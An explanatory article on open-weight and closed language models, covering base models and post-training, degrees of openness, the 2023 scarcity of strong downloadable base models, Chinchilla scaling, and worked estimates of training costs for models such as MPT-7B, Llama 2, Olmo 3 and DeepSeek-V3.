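# Open-Weight and Closed AI Models: Why Good Downloadable Base Models Were Scarce in 2023, and What Training Them Costs

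## What is a base model, and when is it open?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a piece of text and predicts how it continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers build the models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous collection of writing to predict the next piece of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers teach the base model to follow instructions, reason through problems or use tools.

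A model's developer decides whether others can download it. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the owner's products or paid interface. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. This choice matters most for base models, because very few organisations can afford to repeat the pretraining.

### How pretraining makes a base model

Software first cuts text into tokens, which range from one character to a whole word. An older OpenAI tokenizer splits "tokenizer" into "token" and "izer". The model turns the tokens into a prediction by multiplying and adding long lists of numbers, called parameters. Nearly all of these are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network influences another, and most writers use the two words interchangeably. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes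 each, they fill about 810 gigabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Anyone who has that file and a fairly short program to run it has a complete copy of the model.

The weights start out as random numbers, and pretraining gives them useful values. For each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then computes the loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The software shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process on more text. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because these help it predict the next token.

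According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage lasts weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Some developers own the chips, while others use compute providers, the companies and public bodies that sell, rent or grant time on them. Compute here means the calculation itself. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, or in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.

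### One prompt, two responses

A base model has learned only to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B correctly continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to other subjects, including a deadline in an internet gambling law, the rights of plant breeders and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made by post-training that base model, answers in two sentences that name Bush and give the dates of his two terms.

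Both models have learned the fact. The base model's reply looks odd only if you read the prompt as a question. In pretraining data, a phrase like this one is usually part of a web page, with more text after it.

Post-training usually combines several methods. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Instruction fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but only on examples of a request followed by a good reply, so the model learns that format. In preference training, people compare replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they will favour, and the language model then learns by trial and error to write replies that the second model scores highly. A newer method rewards the model when a program can confirm that its answer is right, as with a sum or a piece of code.

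The classic version of the recipe comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write sample replies and rank outputs, then used their work to post-train GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. In 85% of comparisons, the contractors preferred the new model's replies to GPT-3's. They even preferred replies from a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. A separate group who had supplied no training data preferred the post-trained models at about the same rate, which suggests the contractors weren't simply favouring models trained on their own work.

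Researchers disagree about how much of a finished model's skill was already in the base model. Lambert compares the base model to the chassis of a racing car: a team gets most of a season's improvement from work on top of it, but the chassis limits what the team can do. Ai2 raised the average benchmark score of one small model, OLMoE, from 35 to 48 by redoing the post-training and leaving most of the pretraining unchanged. The "superficial alignment hypothesis" makes the stronger claim that post-training teaches little beyond style. Lambert rejects it because base models trained by trial and error on mathematics problems learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then do better on a wide range of reasoning tests. That seems a good reason to drop the hypothesis. The chassis comparison still applies, at least for light post-training, and a weak base model still limits what people can build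 on it.

The line between the two stages is also less sharp than the names suggest. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* announces a model with 400 billion parameters and three releases from a single training run. Trinity-Large-Base comes from the full run of 17 trillion tokens. Trinity-Large-Preview has had light post-training and is ready for chat. The third release is a snapshot taken at 10 trillion tokens, before the developers had added any examples of instructions. Arcee AI considers only this snapshot to be what many people would call a true base model. Its download page, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, recommends it for research and further fine-tuning. So a model with "base" in its name may already have trained on examples of instructions. A developer can also publish only the post-trained weights and keep the base model private.

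### Why outsiders want the base model

Fine-tuning takes a small fraction of the compute that pretraining takes. Ouyang and colleagues measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Instruction fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining compute. For R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, Lambert gives 147,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning and 2.8 million for pretraining its base model, a ratio of about 5%.

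That share is growing. By Lambert's account, a single reinforcement learning experiment can now take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the share is growing fastest for frontier models, the most capable of their time. Competing with those models takes much more than a free base model. Most users want something narrower, and for them adapting a base model still takes far less than pretraining one. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) puts a typical fine-tuning set at 10,000 to 100,000 examples, whereas pretraining uses terabytes of text. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can need even less data. The *International AI Safety Report* cites researchers who got strong results from about 1,000 examples. But distillation still needs a model to train, usually someone else's base model.

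This explains Habibi's finding that few organisations can contribute new pretrained models to the open ecosystem, while many contribute fine-tuned ones. One release can support thousands of derived models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Far fewer groups could pay for a large pretraining run, so most of these models are presumably adaptations of a much smaller set.

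People adapt base models to languages that commercial products handle badly, or to jobs such as drafting legal documents and writing up medical notes. They can run the adapted model on their own machines, so patients' records, for example, never leave the hospital. Some owners of closed models offer a partial substitute by letting customers fine-tune through a paid interface, but they keep the weights and can withdraw the service. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them. This protects people who build on the model, but it also means the developer can't take the model back after someone removes its safeguards.

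### Degrees of openness

The usual way of ranking releases comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). Solaiman, then at Hugging Face, placed systems from 2018 to 2022 on a scale of six levels: fully closed, staged release, access through a hosted application, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. The main example of staged release was GPT-2, which OpenAI published in four sizes over nine months in 2019. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be more open, while more powerful ones, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed.

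Four degrees of openness matter most for anyone hoping to build on a model. Lambert (2026) gives a current example of each in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard in October 2026.

| Degree | What outsiders can do | Current example |
|---|---|---|
| Paid interface only | Send requests to the owner's computers | Anthropic's Claude |
| Weights under a restrictive license | Download, run and fine-tune the model, subject to conditions on some users or uses | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 |
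| Weights under a permissive license | Use, change, sell and pass on the model, as long as they keep the license notice | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 |
| Weights, data and code | Study how the developer trained the model, and train it again | Ai2's Olmo 3 |

A company's releases can differ in how open they are. Zhipu published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the permissive MIT license, but two months later attached an extra condition to GLM-5.3. Some releases also fall between two degrees of openness. For example, Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models.

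A single scale of openness mixes what a developer releases with what the license allows. BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than 1,000 volunteer researchers built in 2022, came with its weights, data and code, and Solaiman put it at the fully open end. But its license restricts certain uses, which makes the license less open than that of GLM-5.2, a model released without its training data.

Companies also use the term "open source" loosely, often for any model that people can download. In software, it means that anyone may read, change and share the code from which a program is built. Releasing only a model's weights gives people less than that, because they can't rebuild the model from them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. Under it, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the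 system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

The Open Source Initiative's definition requires developers to provide information about their training data, but not always the data itself. Some people objected that nobody can fully check or reproduce a model without the original text. According to the organisation's FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the definition allows this because the law often lets developers train on material they may not pass on, such as medical records. Developers must therefore share whatever data they legally can, say where to find or buy the rest, and describe in detail anything they cannot share. The organisation believes a stricter rule would have confined open-source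 AI to a tiny niche. The objectors still have a point, because when much of the data is missing, outsiders have little means of testing whether an "equivalent" system really is equivalent.

Even the softer rule excludes most well-known models. When volunteers tested the definition, Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. BLOOM would probably have passed with a different license. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of training data that the definition requires. Models that meet the standard tend to come from research institutes and public bodies, including a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers. "Open-weight" is the accurate term for most releases, and "fully open" is best kept for models whose developers publish the weights,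 data and code.

Few good base models were free to download in 2023, even though companies were scrambling to get the AI chips that pretraining runs on. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases has only four entries for that year.

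## Which base models could be downloaded in 2023, and how good were they?

Lambert's timeline covers only the key releases. Developers published many more base models in 2022 and 2023, but few came close to the models behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022.

Few large base models could be downloaded in early 2022. In February, EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released GPT-NeoX-20B, a base model with 20 billion parameters. Dozens of large language models existed by then, but *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) lists only five other families larger than GPT-2 that anyone could download. None had more than 13 billion parameters, and one came with code that didn't work. Black and colleagues complained that researchers trained large models and wrote papers about them without releasing them.

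The table below lists twelve families from the next two years, with two closed OpenAI models for comparison. Each row describes the largest model in the family's original report. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%.

The scores for GPT-NeoX, OPT and LLaMA come from *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), those for MPT, Falcon and Llama 2 from *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), and those for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The developers of the other models reported their own scores. Test settings varied from team to team, so a gap of a point or two means little.

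| Model and size | Developer | Released | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 472 billion | 24 | 33.6 |
| OPT, 175 billion | Meta | May 2022 | 300 billion | 1.7 | 26.1 (30-billion version) |
| BLOOM, 176 billion | BigScience volunteers | July 2022 | 366 billion | 2.1 | – |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | Meta | February 2023 | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 63.4 |
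| Cerebras-GPT, 13 billion | Cerebras (US) | March 2023 | 257 billion | 20 | – |
| Pythia, 12 billion | EleutherAI | April 2023 | 300 billion | 25 | – |
| MPT, 30 billion | MosaicML (US) | June 2023 | 1 trillion | 33 | 46.9 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | Meta | July 2023 | 2 trillion | 29 | 68.9 |
| Falcon, 180 billion | Technology Innovation Institute (Abu Dhabi) | September 2023 | 3.5 trillion | 19 | 55.4 (40-billion version) |
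| Mistral, 7 billion | Mistral AI (France) | September 2023 | undisclosed | – | 60.1 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | Alibaba (China) | September 2023 | 3 trillion | 214 | 66.3 |
| Yi, 34 billion | 01.AI (China) | November 2023 | 3.1 trillion | 91 | 76.3 |
| GPT-3.5 (closed) | OpenAI | 2022 | undisclosed | – | 70.0 |
| GPT-4 (closed) | OpenAI | March 2023 | undisclosed | – | 86.4 |

GPT-NeoX, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia were small. In *Cerebras-GPT*, Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) tested all three and a 13-billion-parameter OPT on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage. All four scored between 50.5% and 53.5%.

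EleutherAI built Pythia to let researchers study how models change during training and with size, not to win benchmarks. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on public text in the same fixed order. EleutherAI published 154 snapshots of each model.

OPT and BLOOM are harder to explain, because their largest versions had as many parameters as GPT-3.

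### Large models, too little text

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model, or a smaller one on more text. Training a typical language model takes roughly 6*ND* FLOP, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens, so doubling one without using more compute means halving the other.

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised using most of any extra compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times larger and trained it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Many developers built models this way. Gopher, from Google's sister company DeepMind, had 280 billion parameters, far more than GPT-3, yet both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

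Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was a poor use of compute. The team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best split between size and text in three ways. In one, they trained each model size for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In another, they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and looked for the size at which the loss bottomed out. They also fitted all the results to a formula:

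*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss at the end of pretraining, and *A*, *B*, *E*, α and β are constants the researchers estimated from their runs. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as the training text gets longer. With compute fixed, reducing one of these terms increases the other, and the best model has the smallest sum of the two.

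The three methods gave similar answers. The ideal model size and the ideal number of training tokens both grow roughly with the square root of compute, so with ten times the compute, the best model should be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as many tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb, which is about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on between one and two tokens per parameter.

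Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to how the OpenAI researchers set up their training runs. Training software makes large changes to the weights early on and smaller ones later. The OpenAI team set that schedule for one fixed run length and used the loss partway through as the result for a shorter run. A short run with its own schedule would have done better, so this method underestimated how well models trained on less text could do.

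Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their prediction at full scale by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and an average of 89.8% for human experts. DeepMind published how it trained the model but never released the weights.

The rule has held up fairly well, although Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale. Dey and colleagues also found that about 20 tokens per parameter was best on the Pile, a public collection of text. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, other researchers have confirmed that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. But the best ratio depends on the data, and better text lowers it.

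By the Chinchilla estimates, a model with 175 billion parameters needs 3.7 to 4.2 trillion training tokens, but OPT-175B was trained on about 300 billion. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, had only about 180 billion tokens of text after removing duplicates, so the training run went through much of it more than once. The run used about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the formula 6*ND*. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model with about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. That model would probably have been better, and it could have run on less than a third of the hardware.

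BLOOM's developers learned of the Chinchilla result while their model was training. According to *BLOOM* (2022), they had planned to train on their whole collection of about 341 billion tokens, and decided to add 25 billion more by repeating some of the text, which barely changed the ratio of tokens to parameters. The run used about 1.08 million GPU-hours, slightly more than the 1.02 million Meta used a few months later to train LLaMA-65B, a far better model.

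Too little text can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-3 was as large as OPT-175B and trained on as many tokens, yet it scored 43.9% on MMLU, whereas the 30-billion-parameter OPT barely beat guessing. Zhang and colleagues found that OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten common tasks when given no worked examples, but fell behind on average when given some. They also restarted training manually at least 35 times after hardware failures, and the loss jumped suddenly several times. Differences in training data may matter too, but OpenAI has never published GPT-3's.

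BLOOM was trained on text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, so less of its training data was English. But when given one worked example in the prompt, BLOOM matched or beat OPT-175B on a set of English tasks, so training on many languages was probably not its main problem.

Following the rule also doesn't guarantee a model that people want to download. The rule minimizes the cost of training a model to a given quality, but people who download the model pay only to run it. A smaller model costs less to run, so a small model trained far past 20 tokens per parameter is better value for them.

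Dey and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, averaged 51.2% on seven reasoning tests. EleutherAI's GPT-J, which is slightly smaller but was trained with nearly three times the compute, averaged 55.6%.

### LLaMA and its descendants

Meta built LLaMA on this reasoning. Under the Chinchilla rule, a 10-billion-parameter model would be trained on about 200 billion tokens, but Touvron, Lavril and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion. They trained models of four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens of publicly available text. The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, was less than a tenth of its size, and ran on a single GPU.

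Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and sent the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, under a license that prohibited commercial use. It had similarly required researchers to request access to the largest version of OPT, though anyone could download the versions up to 66 billion parameters. About a week after the LLaMA announcement, in early March, someone posted a link to the model's weights on the internet forum 4chan, and copies spread beyond Meta's control.

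Chatbots based on LLaMA followed almost immediately. In mid-March a Stanford University group released Alpaca, made by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and replies written by an OpenAI model. At the end of the month a team led from the University of California, Berkeley released Vicuna, fine-tuned from the 13-billion-parameter version on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Each project cost a few hundred dollars.

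Both were cases of distillation and depended entirely on Meta's pretraining. Vicuna's developers at first published only the differences between their weights and LLaMA's, so anyone who wanted the model had to get LLaMA first. Companies that kept to Meta's terms could be left without access to LLaMA. Dey and colleagues, at the chip company Cerebras, suspected that LLaMA-13B was better than their own model of that size because it had trained on four times as many tokens, but they couldn't get access to check.

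Later that spring, in the Interconnects newsletter post *Different development paths of LLMs*, Lambert compared open models to wide trees that spread out from a few base models. If base models are rare, each new one "resets" the trees, and everyone can jump ahead by moving their fine-tuning work onto it. Companies with closed models improve more steadily because they keep updating their own base models. LLaMA was the only reset Lambert had seen so far, and the newly released Falcon was a possible second.

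Falcon-40B was not much of an advance over LLaMA. In tests by Touvron, Martin and colleagues, it scored 55.4% on MMLU, below both LLaMA-33B (57.8%) and LLaMA-65B (63.4%). Meta was testing a rival's model, but the team used Falcon's best published score wherever it was higher than their own result.

Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, was much closer to a good downloadable base model. Meta trained it on 40% more text than its predecessor and let most companies use it commercially, and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68.9% on MMLU. Meta held back a 34-billion-parameter version, saying it hadn't had enough time to test it for harmful behaviour.

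Mistral 7B followed in September. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) reported in *Mistral 7B* that it beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark they tried. A hobbyist with one good graphics card could now run a better model than any on the 2022 list.

### Was there really a shortage?

A document leaked from Google in 2023 argued almost the reverse, that open models were plentiful and about to overtake closed ones. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. A moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. Fortune (2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, and reported that the document had circulated inside the company in April.

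Sernau's argument was about speed and cost. In the weeks after the LLaMA leak, outsiders had got language models running on phones and had fine-tuned them on laptops in an evening, using cheap techniques such as low-rank adaptation, which leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers that adjust its behaviour. When an experiment costs a hundred dollars instead of millions, thousands of people can try ideas and build on each other's results. Sernau expected this to beat slow work on giant models, and thought Google should join in rather than compete.

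The document was one employee's opinion, and Patel and Ahmad said they disagreed with it. But in *Leaked Google document*, a blog post from the same day, Willison (2023) called it the most interesting writing about language models in a while.

The number of open models supports Sernau. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a Stanford project that ran 30 models through the same tests, included ten open ones several months before LLaMA was released. By May 2023 dozens of chatbots could be downloaded, and more came out each week. But nearly all the progress Sernau described was fine-tuning, and most of it started from LLaMA. That progress was good evidence that people could do a lot with a strong base model, but little evidence of how many strong base models there were.

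When the document leaked, LLaMA-65B was arguably the only good base model that could be downloaded. It scored 63.4% on MMLU, 6.6 points below GPT-3.5 and 23 points below GPT-4, and Meta had not licensed it for commercial use. A company that wanted a base model for a product had to use a weaker one such as GPT-NeoX-20B, which scored 33.6%.

The comparison is a little unfair to the base models, because OpenAI had post-trained GPT-3.5. When Touvron, Lavril and colleagues briefly fine-tuned LLaMA-65B on instructions, its score rose from 63.4% to 68.9%, so some of the gap came from post-training. In July, Meta's Llama 2 team similarly thought that the best open base models matched GPT-3 and Chinchilla, but that none could replace ChatGPT or Claude, whose owners had paid for extensive fine-tuning and human feedback.

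Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, was the first downloadable base model to score no more than about two points below GPT-3.5 on MMLU. Falcon-180B followed in September. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), written by the model's developers, ranks it among the three best language models in the world, behind GPT-4 and close to Google's PaLM-2-Large.

Yi-34B came out in November, and *Yi* (2024) describes it as generally on par with GPT-3.5 on standard benchmarks. Alibaba first released the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models described in its *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), then a 72-billion-parameter Qwen at the end of November. DeepSeek 67B appeared at almost the same time, and Mistral's Mixtral followed in December. By the end of the year there were at least six such models, only one of them from an American company.

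"Shortage" is a fair description of the first half of 2023 for base models good enough to compete with ChatGPT, but not for open models in general. Lambert's post calls base models rare but also calls the period an "era of abundance". Lambert expected open developers to pick perhaps 10 to 50% of the benchmarks GPT-4 was scored on and beat it on those, while trailing on the rest.

MMLU scores also make the late-2023 models look closer to the closed ones than they were. Llama 2 70B nearly matched GPT-3.5 on MMLU and on school mathematics problems, but on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, it solved 29.9% of the problems while GPT-3.5 solved 48.1%. GPT-4, which had been on sale since March, solved 67%. Nobody released a base model near GPT-4's level in 2023.

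## What did it cost to train one, and what does it cost now?

Cost is an obvious explanation for that gap, but the prices people quoted in 2023 look too small to explain it because they cover only the final run, the single training run that produced the released model. MosaicML priced MPT-7B at about $200,000, and Llama 2 70B works out at roughly $4 million. The developer's total cost is several times larger, and a frontier model costs far more again.

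### Pricing a final run

Anyone can estimate the price of a final run in three steps. The amount of arithmetic is roughly 6*ND* FLOP, for *N* parameters and *D* training tokens. Dividing that by the work one chip gets through in an hour gives the GPU-hours, and multiplying by the hourly price gives the cost:

cost = 6*ND* ÷ (*S* × *U* × 3,600) × *P*

*S* is the chip's top speed in FLOP per second, 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour, and *P* is the price of one chip for an hour. *U* is utilization, the share of the top speed that goes into training the model. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

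MPT-7B is the easiest example because MosaicML published nearly every number needed to calculate its training cost. They are in the release announcement, *Introducing MPT-7B*, now on the website of Databricks, which bought MosaicML.

1. The model has 6.7 billion parameters and MosaicML trained it on one trillion tokens, so the run took 6 × 6.7 billion × 1 trillion = 4.0 × 10²² FLOP.
2. MosaicML used Nvidia's A100 chip, whose top speed is 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At that speed the job would take about 36,000 GPU-hours. MosaicML actually used 440 chips for 9.5 days, or 440 × 9.5 × 24 = 100,320 GPU-hours. Utilization was therefore about 36%, or 37% if you round the model up to 7 billion parameters.
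3. At $2 per GPU-hour, 100,320 GPU-hours cost about $200,000.

MosaicML advertised utilization of 40 to 60% on its platform. The 9.5 days also covered saving copies of the model, testing it and recovering from four hardware failures, which probably explains the lower figure. The $2 was the company's rate for customers who reserved chips in advance. MosaicML sold training as a service, and Willison (2023) thought the release was mainly meant to show how cheap that service was. Other buyers had to negotiate their own rates, and may have struggled to find 440 chips that spring.

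Llama 2 70B needed about 21 times as much arithmetic, or 6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Touvron, Martin and colleagues report 1,720,320 GPU-hours on A100s, which implies a utilization of about 44%. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost $3.4 million. Meta used the version of the chip with more memory, for which MosaicML charged $2.50 per GPU-hour, and at that rate the run would have cost $4.3 million.

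Training all four sizes of Llama 2 took 3.3 million GPU-hours, including a 34-billion-parameter version that Meta never released. People often quote that total for Llama 2, which nearly doubles the price of the 70-billion-parameter model. The unreleased model took 1.04 million GPU-hours. It was less than half the size of the 70-billion-parameter model but used 60% as many hours, because utilization was only about 35%. So the formula can be off by a quarter even when the same company trains two models on the same amount of text.

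When a developer doesn't publish its GPU-hours, outsiders have to guess the utilization and the price. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed a utilization of 15 to 35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The highest cost within those ranges is almost five times the lowest, so a single dollar figure for an undisclosed run is only a rough guess.

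The formula also explains why large models are so much more expensive to train. *Reducing the Barriers to Entry for Foundation Model Training* (2024) combines it with the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, which makes the compute 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or 120*N*². Doubling a model's size under this rule therefore takes four times the compute. For a trillion parameters, the paper estimates about 28 million GPU-hours on a chip that runs constantly at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $140 million.

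### What the final run leaves out

Developers run many experiments before the final training run. They try different mixtures of text, settings and designs on small models, and some of their large runs fail. MosaicML's engineers spent six months fixing hardware failures and sudden jumps in the loss before they trained MPT-7B, and the $200,000 cost doesn't include any of that work.

The best measurement of this hidden development work comes from Ai2. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the GPU-hours used for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The final runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, including about 1.05 million to pretrain the larger model. Development took another 6.85 million, or 82% of the total. At $2 per GPU-hour, the final runs cost about $3 million and the total was about $16.7 million. These figures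 exclude 4.9 million GPU-hours that Ai2 used on slower AMD chips in a supercomputer to generate artificial training text.

In an earlier study of models up to 13 billion parameters, Morrison and others at Ai2 put development's share of compute at about 50%. They attribute the rise since then to the number of stages in modern training, each of which needs its own experiments. Experiments took 68.5% of the compute for pretraining and more than 91% for every stage of post-training. Even a team that wanted only a base model would therefore have spent about three times the cost of the final pretraining runs.

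Post-training for reasoning has become expensive too. The reasoning version of the 32-billion-parameter model needed about 97,000 GPU-hours on top of the base model, while the version that only follows instructions needed about 7,000. During reinforcement learning, the reasoning model generated answers averaging over 10,000 tokens each. Generating them took about eight times as long as training on them, and the training GPUs were idle about three-quarters of the time.

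Ai2 is a research institute, so its ratio might not hold for other developers. But *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), a similar accounting for the speech model Moshi, found that final runs took an even smaller share of the compute, between 0.9% and 15.5% depending on the part of the model and the stage of training.

Company accounts also suggest that most spending on compute for research and development goes to work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu, who work with the AI research group Epoch AI, compared three companies' spending on this compute with the estimated price of their final runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, 9.6% of it on final runs. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai (the maker of GLM, also known as Zhipu) had to disclose their spending before they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million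 in a year, 22.6% of it on final runs, and Z.ai had spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs.

These percentages cover a year of a company's research, including models it never released, so they don't give the full cost of any one model. They are also very uncertain. MiniMax's share, for example, falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training compute Denain and Wu had to guess. Still, no recent developer measured so far used most of its research compute for final training runs.

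### Chips, staff and energy

A GPU-hour price also leaves out the large costs of staff and of any chips the developer bought. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tried to include both in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, which estimates the cost of models in three ways.

Cottier and colleagues prefer to calculate the amortized cost, which is the value the hardware lost during the training run plus the electricity. Old chips lose value because newer ones do more work per dollar, and they assume that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year. On average, AI chips made up 44% of the amortized cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the cables and switches that join the servers 17%, and electricity 9%.

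A simpler method, which multiplies chip-hours by the rental price at the time, gave figures about twice as high on average. It probably overstates what the largest developers pay, because they own their chips or have private deals.

Cottier and colleagues looked at 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when released. The amortized cost of training such a model grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9, and the cost of renting the hardware to train one grew 2.5-fold a year. GPT-4 was the most expensive model in the data, at an amortized $40 million. If the trend had continued, the most expensive run would have cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

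The $40 million is a small part of what OpenAI or its partners had to pay before the run could begin. The hardware that trained GPT-4 cost an estimated $800 million, though it kept most of its value after the run because the chips could train or serve other models.

The third method covers all development costs, including experiments and staff. It takes far more work, so Cottier and colleagues applied it only to GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the total, hardware for 47 to 64% and energy for only 2 to 6%. Excluding employee equity, the staff portion falls to between a fifth and a third. OpenAI credited 25 people on GPT-3 and 284 on GPT-4, and the amortized cost of hardware, including experiments, rose from $4 million to $90 million.

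The staff figures are uncertain because Cottier and colleagues had to guess how much time each credited person spent on a model, usually with a median of 20%, and took pay from public salary websites. They assumed that development used 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. The ratio for Olmo 3 was 5.6, so their figures for experiments may be too low for later models. They also left out the cost of data centre buildings and of buying or licensing training data.

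### How DeepSeek's $5.6 million became a total

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and described it as the strongest open base model available. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives an unusually complete account of the final run. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or just under two months. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000 more, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 2.788 million GPU-hours comes to $5.576 million.

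DeepSeek-V3's reported training cost is plausible. The model has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only about 37 billion of them, and only those count in the compute formula. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only about four times the figure for Llama 2 70B. At the H800's 16-bit top speed, the reported hours imply a utilization of about 35%, similar to MosaicML's. If every token had passed through all 671 billion parameters, pretraining would have taken 18 times the compute and cost nearly $100 million.

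The $5.576 million covers only part of the cost of developing the model. The report states in its next sentence that the figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see how much it matters. The figure also leaves out salaries and, because it assumes a rental price, the cost of buying the cluster.

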